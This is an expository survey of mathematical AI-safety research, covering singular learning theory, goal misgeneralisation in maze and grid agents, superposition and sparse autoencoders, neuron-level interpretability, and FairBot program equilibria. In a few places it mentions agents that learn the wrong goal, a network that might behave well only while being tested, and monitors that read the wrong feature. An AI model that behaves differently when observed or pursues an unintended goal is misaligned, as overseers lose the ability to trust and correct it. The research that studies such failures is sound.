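Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts by measuring how common good solutions are, using the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most a small fixed number ε.

If a single weight *w* between −1 and 1 has loss *w*², the loss is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. With two weights and the loss *a*² + *b*², the settings with loss at most ε fill a disc of area πε, which approaches zero much faster than 2√ε as ε gets smaller.

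The loss *a*²*b*² also has two weights, but it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The optimal settings therefore form a cross along the two axes, and the near-optimal ones surround it. Their area within the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with natural logarithms here and below. At ε = 0.0001, this loss has about 700 times as many near-optimal settings as *a*² + *b*².

| Loss | Share of settings with loss at most 0.0001 | Learning coefficient λ | Multiplicity *m* |
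|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| *a*² + *b*² | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| *a*²*b*² | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

The last two columns come from a general rule. For a wide class of losses, the volume of near-optimal settings behaves like

*c* ε<sup>λ</sup> (log(1/ε))<sup>*m*−1</sup>

as ε shrinks, where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and *m* is the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that near-optimal settings are more plentiful. In a regular model, where one best setting sits at the bottom of a bowl, λ is half the number of weights. In a singular model it is often smaller.

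Neural networks are singular. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to *a*²*b*². When *a* is zero, *b* can take any value without changing the loss. Large networks have many freedoms of this kind. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output.

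### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learning, which differs from the training procedure described earlier because it keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights instead of settling on one. The learner starts with a distribution called the prior and adjusts the probability of each setting according to how well that setting predicted the data. The result is called the posterior distribution.

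To judge the model as a whole, one averages the probability that each setting gave to the *n* observations, using the prior as the weighting. Minus the logarithm of this average is the free energy *F*<sub>*n*</sub>, which is low when the model predicted the data well. Under Watanabe's conditions, which include that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly,

*F*<sub>*n*</sub> = *nS*<sub>*n*</sub> + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded random term

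Here *nS*<sub>*n*</sub> is the score the true distribution would get on the data, which no model can beat on average. The next two terms are the complexity penalty, which arises because the right weights aren't known in advance.

With 1,000 observations, log *n* is about 6.9 and log log *n* about 1.9. A regular model with two weights has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, so its penalty is about 6.9. The singular example has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2, so its penalty is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5. Because free energy is a logarithm, the gap of 5.4 makes the data about 220 times more probable under the singular model, if one ignores the bounded terms. Those terms may well matter at this sample size, but the gap grows with *n*.

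The coefficient also determines the average error on new data from the same source, which is about λ/*n*. This explains how a network with far more weights than training examples could predict well, since the number of weights no longer sets the penalty. Among solutions that fit perfectly, the posterior gives increasing weight to those with the smallest λ. This makes precise the old idea that learning favours simple explanations, where a solution is "simple" if many nearby settings of the weights work equally well.

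### Measuring the coefficient in a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for small models using algebraic geometry. For larger networks, Edmund Lau and co-authors proposed an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025). It measures the volume only around the weights that training reached, so this version of the coefficient is called local.

The estimator wanders around the trained weights and records how much the loss rises. Each step combines a small move downhill, a random nudge, and a weak pull back towards the starting point. If many directions are free, the nudges do little damage and the estimate is low. The formula is

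λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where β = 1/log *n* weakens the influence of the data so that the sampler can move around. It gives the right answer for the loss *w*². The sampled values of *w* follow a bell curve on which *w*² averages 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2.

Lau and co-authors applied the estimator to networks with up to 100 million weights. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Jesse Hoogland and co-authors tracked the coefficient as two transformers were trained, one of them a language model. Training divided into distinct periods, and changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in how the networks worked and behaved.

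Related methods measure how the local geometry responds when the mix of training data changes slightly. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and co-authors used these responses to group pieces of text by their effect on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They found 510 clusters, such as variable names at the start of equations. In most of the 30 clusters they inspected at random, a single theme described more than 90% of the contents. The billion-parameter study that Levine cites, from Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, applied this approach to Pythia-1.4B and found tens of thousands of candidate structures. They are only candidates because finding texts that affect a network in similar ways does not yet identify a part of the network with a known function.

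In *Timaeus in 2024*, the organisation acknowledged that it had not shown whether its methods would scale to frontier models or make a difference to safety. The Pythia study is progress on scale, but a frontier model with a trillion weights would be about 700 times larger than the model in that study.

Ji, Wang and Sun ran a stricter test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), comparing the local coefficient with a mechanism they had identified by other means. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. They switched off parts of the network to see which ones the skill depended on, and traced it to 26 of the model's 144 components. Removing the information about which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same amount of random information hardly changed it.

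They then estimated the local coefficient of each component. Components with larger coefficients tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, though the researchers had identified the mechanism only on artificial strings.

Their finding about the sampler may be more serious. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this left the sampler drawing from little more than the prior. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only samples that preserved the predictions, so their 0.64 isn't evidence that the usual method works. Earlier estimates for large language models may still reflect something real, but it is doubtful that they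 measure the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

### Does gradient descent learn like a Bayesian?

Even with a perfect estimate of λ, a larger problem would remain, because Watanabe's theorem concerns a learner that weighs all settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path downhill from its starting point.

The Bayesian posterior and gradient descent can favor different solutions on the loss *a*²*b*². As data accumulate, the posterior slowly gathers around the origin, because the near-optimal region is widest there. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps *a*² − *b*² constant. If it starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, that constant is 0.75, so it stops at *b* = 0 and *a* ≈ 0.87, well away from the origin. It reaches the origin only if *a* and *b* start out equal in size.

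Practical training is noisier, since each step uses a small random batch of data, and the noise may bring it closer to Bayesian learning. Levine also cites Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue, who derive gradient descent and several related algorithms as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But an approximate rule for updating weights doesn't guarantee that training and Bayesian learning end up favouring the same solutions. In a December 2025 talk at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's Focus Period, "Mathematical Science of AI Safety", Ronan Hitchcock was still trying to state the question "Is training Bayesian learning?" more precisely.

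### A network that learns in steps

Deep linear networks are a promising place to join the two theories, because mathematicians can solve the equations for their training exactly in some cases. Such a network leaves out the function σ and only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. It can compute no more than a single matrix can, but its training is more complicated because the loss depends on products of weights.

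Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the solution in 2014. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. In a two-layer network that starts from small, suitably aligned weights, the learned strength *a* of each pattern follows

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while *a* is close to zero, then speeds up, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Strong patterns therefore come first. Suppose there are two patterns, of strengths 3 and 1, both starting at one millionth, with τ = 1. The network has half learned the strong one at time 2.5 and the weak one at time 6.9. The total squared error begins at 3² + 1² = 10, drops to about 1, stays there for a while, and then drops to 0.

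Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proved in 2023 that two-layer networks with a nonlinear σ, like linear networks, learn in stages when the right answer depends on only a few of the inputs.

Levine's problem MAIS-07 is about whether a local coefficient rises in steps as the error falls in steps. On each flat stretch between drops, the network is near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The ordinary local coefficient doesn't make sense there, because many neighbouring settings have a lower loss and their volume doesn't shrink to zero. The problem is to find a version that works at saddles, calculate it for deep linear networks, and prove or refute that it rises with every drop in the error.

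Levine suggests measuring the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This candidate conflicts with the conjectured picture even in the smallest case, with one pattern and one weight per layer, where the loss is (*s* − *ab*)². Near the saddle at *a* = *b* = 0, the loss differs from *s*² by about 2*sab*, so the volume is of order ε log(1/ε) and the exponent is 1. At a solution, where *ab* = *s*, the near-optimal settings form a strip with a width of order √ε, so the exponent is 1/2. The exponent therefore falls between the saddle and the solution, whereas the conjectured picture has it rising, so either the candidate or the picture needs changing. As a first check, Levine proposes running the existing estimator, which works at any setting of the weights, along a simulated staircase.

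### The mouse and the cheese

The opposing staircases do appear in experiments with larger networks. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended Watanabe's theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They proved their theorem under a condition that holds, for example, when every move has only one possible outcome and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

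According to their theory, a simpler strategy can beat a better one while data are scarce. The preference changes at a sample size *n* for which

*n*/log *n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret)

Suppose the better strategy has a coefficient larger by 10 and a regret smaller by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the posterior shifts to the better strategy at about 9,100 samples. Before that, it puts more weight on the worse strategy, even when the learning is working correctly.

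The researchers tested the theory on a game in which a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid to reach a piece of cheese. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random place in the rest. Training passed through three phases, with fairly abrupt changes between them. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 training runs, the estimated coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, while the regret fell.

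If training had stopped in the middle phase, the mouse would have been capable but had the wrong goal. More training corrected the goal because heading for the corner lost reward in the games with randomly placed cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese would have earned the same reward, and no number of such games could have distinguished the two strategies. Langosco's coin agent was in that position. In the Bayesian theory, the preference between two such strategies then depends only on the coefficient, which favours the simpler one.

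Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between their posterior and gradient descent remains open. Their experiment is evidence for the predicted pattern in one simple game, but not evidence that the theorem is relevant to training in general.

### Forecasting which goal an agent will pursue

The task in MAIS-08, the one-dimensional coin game described earlier, is to predict which goal a network will learn. For linear rules, a small calculation shows why the input encoding determines the answer.

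Suppose the rule takes two inputs, a constant 1 and the distance to the coin, which is positive when the coin is to the right. The agent moves right if the weighted sum of the inputs is positive and left if it is negative. In training, the coin is always 5 cells to the right. The weights start at zero and gradient descent changes them in proportion to the inputs, so they end up in the ratio 1 to 5. If the coin is then 3 cells to the left, the weighted sum is proportional to 1 − 15, which is negative, so the agent moves left and reaches the coin.

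If the distance is instead recorded as a fraction of a ten-cell level, the training input becomes 0.5, the weights end up in the ratio 1 to 0.5, and the test input is −0.3. The total is now proportional to 1 − 0.15, so the agent moves right, away from the coin. The data contain the same information as before, in different units.

Some standard approximations for infinitely wide networks lead to the same conclusion as the linear theorem. The unsolved cases begin with networks of width two.

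*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the forecasting problem experimentally. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Many agents had two stages of training with different target objects. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

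Their forecasting model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and that training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Say the level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a black cross gives "black" 5 and "cross" 5. If the next target is a red cross, "cross" already supplies 5, so training splits the missing 5 equally between the two features, raising "cross" to 7.5 and "red" to 2.5. The red cross is worth 10, but the black cross is worth 12.5, so the agent would still prefer its old target. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. In the experiments, shapes usually mattered more than colours.

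The model has only 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Watanabe's theory doesn't yet offer such forecasts from training history for these agents. But nobody derived the model from the mathematics of training, so there is little reason to trust it outside these mazes. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so the model may not have captured the effects of order very accurately.

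### When the simplest solution is the wrong one

One can accept all of Watanabe's mathematics and still doubt that it helps with safety. A small coefficient means that many nearby weights do equally well on the training data. It does not guarantee that the network does what its designers wanted, as Levine concedes. In the cheese game, the intended strategy had the largest coefficient of the three, so the preference for simplicity worked against the designers. The coefficient also depends only on the training loss, so two networks could have the same coefficient and behave quite differently on other data. One of them might behave well only while people are testing it.

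A small local coefficient might at least indicate a mechanism people can understand. Problem MAIS-06 tests this possibility on addition modulo an odd number *p*, in which 3 + 4 = 2 when *p* is 5. Trained networks often perform such sums by turning numbers into waves, and a suitable network can do so exactly with each active neuron using a single frequency. The problem is to determine whether, within a bounded region around one of these wave solutions, every exact solution with the smallest local coefficient has the same form. The first nontrivial case is *p* = 5 with nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple in Watanabe's sense and still not be easy to understand.

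The best reply to the sceptic is that the theory is useful for forecasting what a network will learn, even if it can't certify that the network is safe. If designers know that training will favour a shortcut, they can change the data so that the shortcut fails more often, as placing the cheese at random did. This seems right, but such forecasts only help with shortcuts someone has thought of, and they require a theory of gradient descent that doesn't exist yet.

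A more modest use of the local coefficient would be to warn developers during training that something in the network had reorganised, and perhaps when. UK AISI lists as an open question whether changes in the coefficient could predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. Ji and colleagues point out that geometric measurements cannot by themselves reveal which computation has changed, so someone would still have to look inside the network to find out what had formed.

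## Can the concepts inside a network be recovered?

Researchers can recover some of the concepts in a trained network, but they often can't tell whether these are the ones the network uses or only a convenient description of its activations. Part of the difficulty is purely mathematical, because a network may store more concepts than it can represent separately. But in late 2026, several groups reported that the basic units of language models are easier to understand than most researchers had believed.

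The activations of one layer form a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space. In a typical language model *n* is a few thousand, but the model seems to represent millions of concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and co-authors proposed in 2022, the network stores each concept as a direction in this space. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, these directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so.

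### Five concepts in a plane

Levine illustrates this with five concepts in two dimensions. Each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. The activation is the sum of the arrows of the active concepts. One reads a concept back by projecting the activation onto that concept's arrow.

If concepts 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, reading concept 1 gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from concept 2. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the general formula. If concept *j* has strength *x*<sub>*j*</sub> and direction *v*<sub>*j*</sub>, reading concept *i* gives

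*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) *x*<sub>*j*</sub>

In this case the interference is mostly harmless. The readings for the three inactive concepts are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns all of those into zero. But if concepts 1 and 3 are active instead, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly in the direction of concept 2. No method can distinguish this from concept 2 being weakly active on its own. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

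How well concepts can be recovered also depends on the method used to read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two concepts that share a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the concepts' strengths and are never negative. ReLU(*h*) returns the first strength and ReLU(−*h*) the second, unless both concepts are active. Two unrelated concepts that are each active on 1% of inputs are both active on only one input in 10,000. As the concepts become rarer, the error from reading with ReLU becomes negligible, while a purely linear method always misses at least half of each concept's variation. Elhage and co-authors found concepts arranged in such opposite pairs in small trained networks, and also in triangles and pentagons, depending on how sparse and how important the concepts were.

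### Room for millions of concepts

Two classical facts make this kind of storage plausible in high dimensions. The first is that a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For any small ε, the number of directions that can fit with all their overlaps between −ε and ε grows exponentially with ε²*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Choosing directions at random already gives about e<sup>ε²*n*/4</sup> of them. With 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.1, that is about 72 billion directions, and doubling the dimensions squares this number.

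The second fact comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a short list of measurements. The directions of all *m* concepts form the columns of a matrix Φ, called the dictionary. An activation is *y* = Φ*x*, where *x* lists the strength of each concept. Infinitely many lists would produce the same *y*, and compressed sensing picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the pentagon, the arrow for concept 2 could come from concept 2 with strength 1, or from concepts 1 and 3 with strength 1.62 each. The sums are 1 and 3.24, so the method picks concept 2 alone.

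A theorem of Emmanuel Candès, later sharpened by others, shows that this choice is always right if at most *s* concepts are active and the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every list with at most 2*s* non-zero entries. Two lists with at most *s* active concepts each differ in at most 2*s* entries, so under this condition they can't produce the same activation unless they are identical. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition with high probability once *n* exceeds a constant times *s* log(*m*/*s*). For a million concepts with 100 active at once, *s* log(*m*/*s*) is about 920, so a few thousand dimensions might be enough.

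However, the theorem applies to an observer who can solve an optimisation problem for every activation, whereas the network's next layer has only a matrix and a simple function like ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to read every combination of *s* active concepts, the width must grow almost as fast as *s*², which is on the order of 10,000 here. So an outside observer might be able to recover concepts that the next layer can't easily read.

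### When nobody knows the directions

Compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary, but nobody knows the dictionary of a trained network. Researchers have to work out the directions and the strengths together from the activations they record when they run inputs through the network. This problem is called dictionary learning.

Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation *y* into strengths *c* = ReLU(*Wy* + *b*) and rebuilds the activation as Ψ*c*, where the columns of Ψ are its candidate directions, each of length 1. Training minimises the average of

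½|*y* − Ψ*c*|² + λ(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The resulting directions are often easier to interpret than the network's neurons.

If every activation is an exactly sparse combination of a dictionary's columns, and the combinations are varied enough, the data provably determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of those columns, and a little noise causes only small errors. Real activations don't meet these conditions, because concepts occur together.

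Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions, and every text about a dog is also about an animal. The correct dictionary describes a dog text with a strength of 1 in each direction, for a penalty of 2λ. Replacing the "dog" direction with one halfway between the two lets a single strength of √2 describe the same text, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The penalty for texts about other animals stays the same. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly, so the wrong one has the lower loss. But its "animal" strength is zero for dog texts, so an engineer who used that strength to detect texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs.

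MAIS-03, from Levine's collection of open problems, is to determine when every dictionary that minimises the loss has the true directions, and when it merges some of them. The givens are the coherence (the largest overlap between any two directions), the sparsity, the number of samples and the pattern of co-occurrence. With a solution, an engineer who had found a direction for deception, for example, could work out whether the data made a merger likely and, if so, collect more varied examples.

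Even a complete solution might not describe the autoencoders people train. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran a related experiment from the same repository. The data came from a known dictionary of 256 directions in 64 dimensions, and in most settings some concepts appeared only alongside a "parent" concept, as "dog" does with "animal". None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the dictionary, and none merged two directions.

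The autoencoders still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly. A typical true direction had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest learned one, while recovery required 0.95. The closest of 256 random directions would score about 0.34. The autoencoders used at least 75 directions at a time on average, although no more than about eight concepts were typically active. That is more directions than the space has dimensions, so good reconstruction is unsurprising and is little evidence that the concepts are right. Doubling the training in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia tested only the simplest design, and newer ones may do better, but a theorem about the best possible dictionary is less useful if training doesn't find that dictionary.

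Researchers have no list of true directions to compare against in real language models, so they rely on indirect scores, such as how well a written description of a direction predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these measures.

### Training a network to be readable

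Designers could instead build networks whose concepts are easier to recover. MAIS-04 addresses this trade-off in the small ReLU networks where the pentagons appeared, for which the experimenter knows the concepts. The problem is to find the lowest possible loss when no two directions may overlap by more than μ, given the number of concepts, the number of neurons and the sparsity. An engineer could use the answer to work out how much performance to give up for a given gain in legibility.

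A first case to settle is whether penalising the average squared overlap during training reduces the largest overlap. In the pentagon, the average squared overlap is 0.375 and the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is 0.81. Two perpendicular arrows combined with three arrows 120° apart also have an average of 0.375, even when one of the three points in the same direction as one of the perpendicular pair. The two concepts that share a direction then can't be separated. The penalty is the same for both arrangements, although the ordinary loss might differ.

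Researchers have tried something similar on real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes work that further trained a language model alongside a sparse autoencoder while pushing the autoencoder's directions closer to perpendicular. This made the concepts easier to recover reliably. Nobody knows how close such methods come to the best possible trade-off. A solution to MAIS-04 would establish that trade-off for the small networks.

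### Networks that learn multiplication tables

Group multiplication is a cleaner test because mathematicians already understand the structure a network should learn. A group is a set with an operation that can be undone, such as addition modulo *p*. Researchers train a network on part of the group's multiplication table and examine how it fills in the rest.

The waves that networks use for addition modulo *p* work like a clock. Each number *a* becomes an angle of 360° × *a*/*p*, or a multiple of that angle, and the network adds the angles. When *p* is 5, the sum 3 + 4 becomes 216° + 288° = 504°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 144°, the angle for 2.

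In other groups, such as the six ways of rearranging three objects, the order of multiplication matters and angles are no longer enough. A representation instead assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Irreducible representations are the ones that don't split into smaller representations. The group of six rearrangements has three, of sizes 1, 1 and 2. For every finite group, the squares of these sizes add up to the number of elements, which here is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

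In the representation of size 2, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of a triangle. To find the product of *a* and *b*, one can multiply their matrices, multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for every other candidate. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found that trained networks compute products using some of the group's irreducible representations.

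This method provably gives correct products, but researchers have only observed that trained networks use it. Giovanni Marchetti and co-authors have proved more about a different class of networks, in which the function they compute determines their weights, up to a change of basis at each neuron. If shifting the input by a group element never changes the output, each neuron's weights must form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map. If the weights are also orthonormal, one can recover the group's entire multiplication table from them. The theorem assumes that the finished network has these properties and doesn't show that training will produce them.

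Two training runs on the same group can also produce different representations. In MAIS-05, a network with one hidden layer is trained on a fixed group, starting from random weights and with a penalty on large weights. The problem is to find the probability of each possible set of representations as a function of the network's width and the penalty's strength. This is the question of which solution training selects, in a setting where researchers can recognise the solutions. With the answer, an engineer could forecast which of several correct algorithms a network would learn, and perhaps choose the width or penalty to favour one, though so far only for networks trained on multiplication tables.

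### Predicting a concept without using it

Suppose that when a language model continues "The keys on the table …" with "is" or "are", one number in its activations records whether the subject is plural and another records whether the subject ends in *s*. The two agree in most sentences, so a probe (a simple rule for predicting a concept from activations) could use either to predict whether the subject is plural. If the next layer uses only the first number, changing the second has no effect on the verb. A monitor that used the second number would pass most tests but fail on "the children" or "the bus".

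To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace an activation's component along some direction with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and reserve the top for claims tested by intervention.

Even when the network does use a concept, the direction that reads it best may not be the one that changes it best. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). The direction (1, −0.75) reads the first without interference from the second, because its dot product with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But adding (1, −0.75) would raise the first concept by 1.56 and also lower the second by 0.94, so strengthening only the first requires adding (1, 0) instead.

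Levine describes a proposal by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch to redefine angles in activation space so that independent concepts count as perpendicular. The direction used to read a concept would then match the direction used to change it. In some cases the two already seem to match without this change. Andy Arditi and co-authors found a single direction in each of several public chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

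### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A well-known example is a neuron in a vision network that fired for cats' faces but also for car fronts. Superposition became the standard explanation for such mixed responses. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the field's classic examples.

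Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and estimates that about 90% of these sides in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The 90% is a rough figure from preliminary audits, and it depends on the weakest activation counted and on the definition of a single job.

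The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

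Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password cracker and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. I find this the most persuasive of the results, since 

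a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector, and one packed with unrelated concepts should push several of them together.

If these findings hold up, part of the dictionary is already known. For a concept that belongs to a single neuron, the direction would be the vector the neuron adds, which can be read from the weights, and the strength would be how strongly the neuron fires, which anyone running the model can record. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoders.

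Superposition, which Shi and colleagues define by overlapping directions, can occur even when each neuron has a clear job. A language model has far more neurons than its layers have dimensions for passing on results, so the vectors the neurons add must overlap. Shi and colleagues use this definition because messy neurons can have a cause other than superposition. For example, two concepts along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't interfere with each other, yet both activate the first neuron.

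There are also too many active neurons for the recovery theorem to apply to their combined output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, many times the few thousand dimensions available. Researchers can still record each neuron separately, but they then have a very large number of readable parts to make sense of. The same group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure but has not yet published results.

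Many useful concepts are also spread over several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Building a better detector may require combining neurons. If the combination is learned from examples, concepts that always occur together will be as hard to separate as "dog" and "animal".

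## What is an agent, and when can agents trust each other?

If people learn to read the internals of an AI system, other AI systems may be able to read them too. Two programs that can read each other's code can provably cooperate in a situation where ordinary game theory predicts betrayal. Such a program's goals and beliefs are harder to establish. Someone who knows a capable agent's goal can work out its beliefs from its behaviour, but behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both.

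### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 2.

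In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code before choosing. The program CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 1 point. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium when neither player can gain by switching.

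This cooperation is brittle. A CliqueBot written in Python defects against one written in C++, and against a copy of itself with a single added comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers.

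Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to defect because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them got it right at first.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

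The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □*P* for the sentence "PA has a proof of *P*", which PA itself can express. Löb's theorem is that

if PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can prove *P* itself. This may be surprising, since □*P* → *P* means only that *P* is true if it is provable in PA.

Let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The argument has four steps.

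1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so PA proves □*B* → *A*. By the same reasoning, PA proves □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" can easily be turned into a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*, so PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. Combining these, PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

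The proof of Löb's theorem explains the surprising last step. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then *P*". If PA proves ψ, it can check that proof, so it also proves that ψ is provable (□ψ), and *P* follows. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □*P*. By assumption it proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □ψ → *P*. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. It can check this proof too, so it proves □ψ, and therefore *P*.

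FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. To do so, it would need a proof in PA of the false statement that the program cooperates, and PA proves no false statements if its axioms are true.

Löb's theorem favours whichever action a program takes when it finds a proof, and that action need not be cooperation. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

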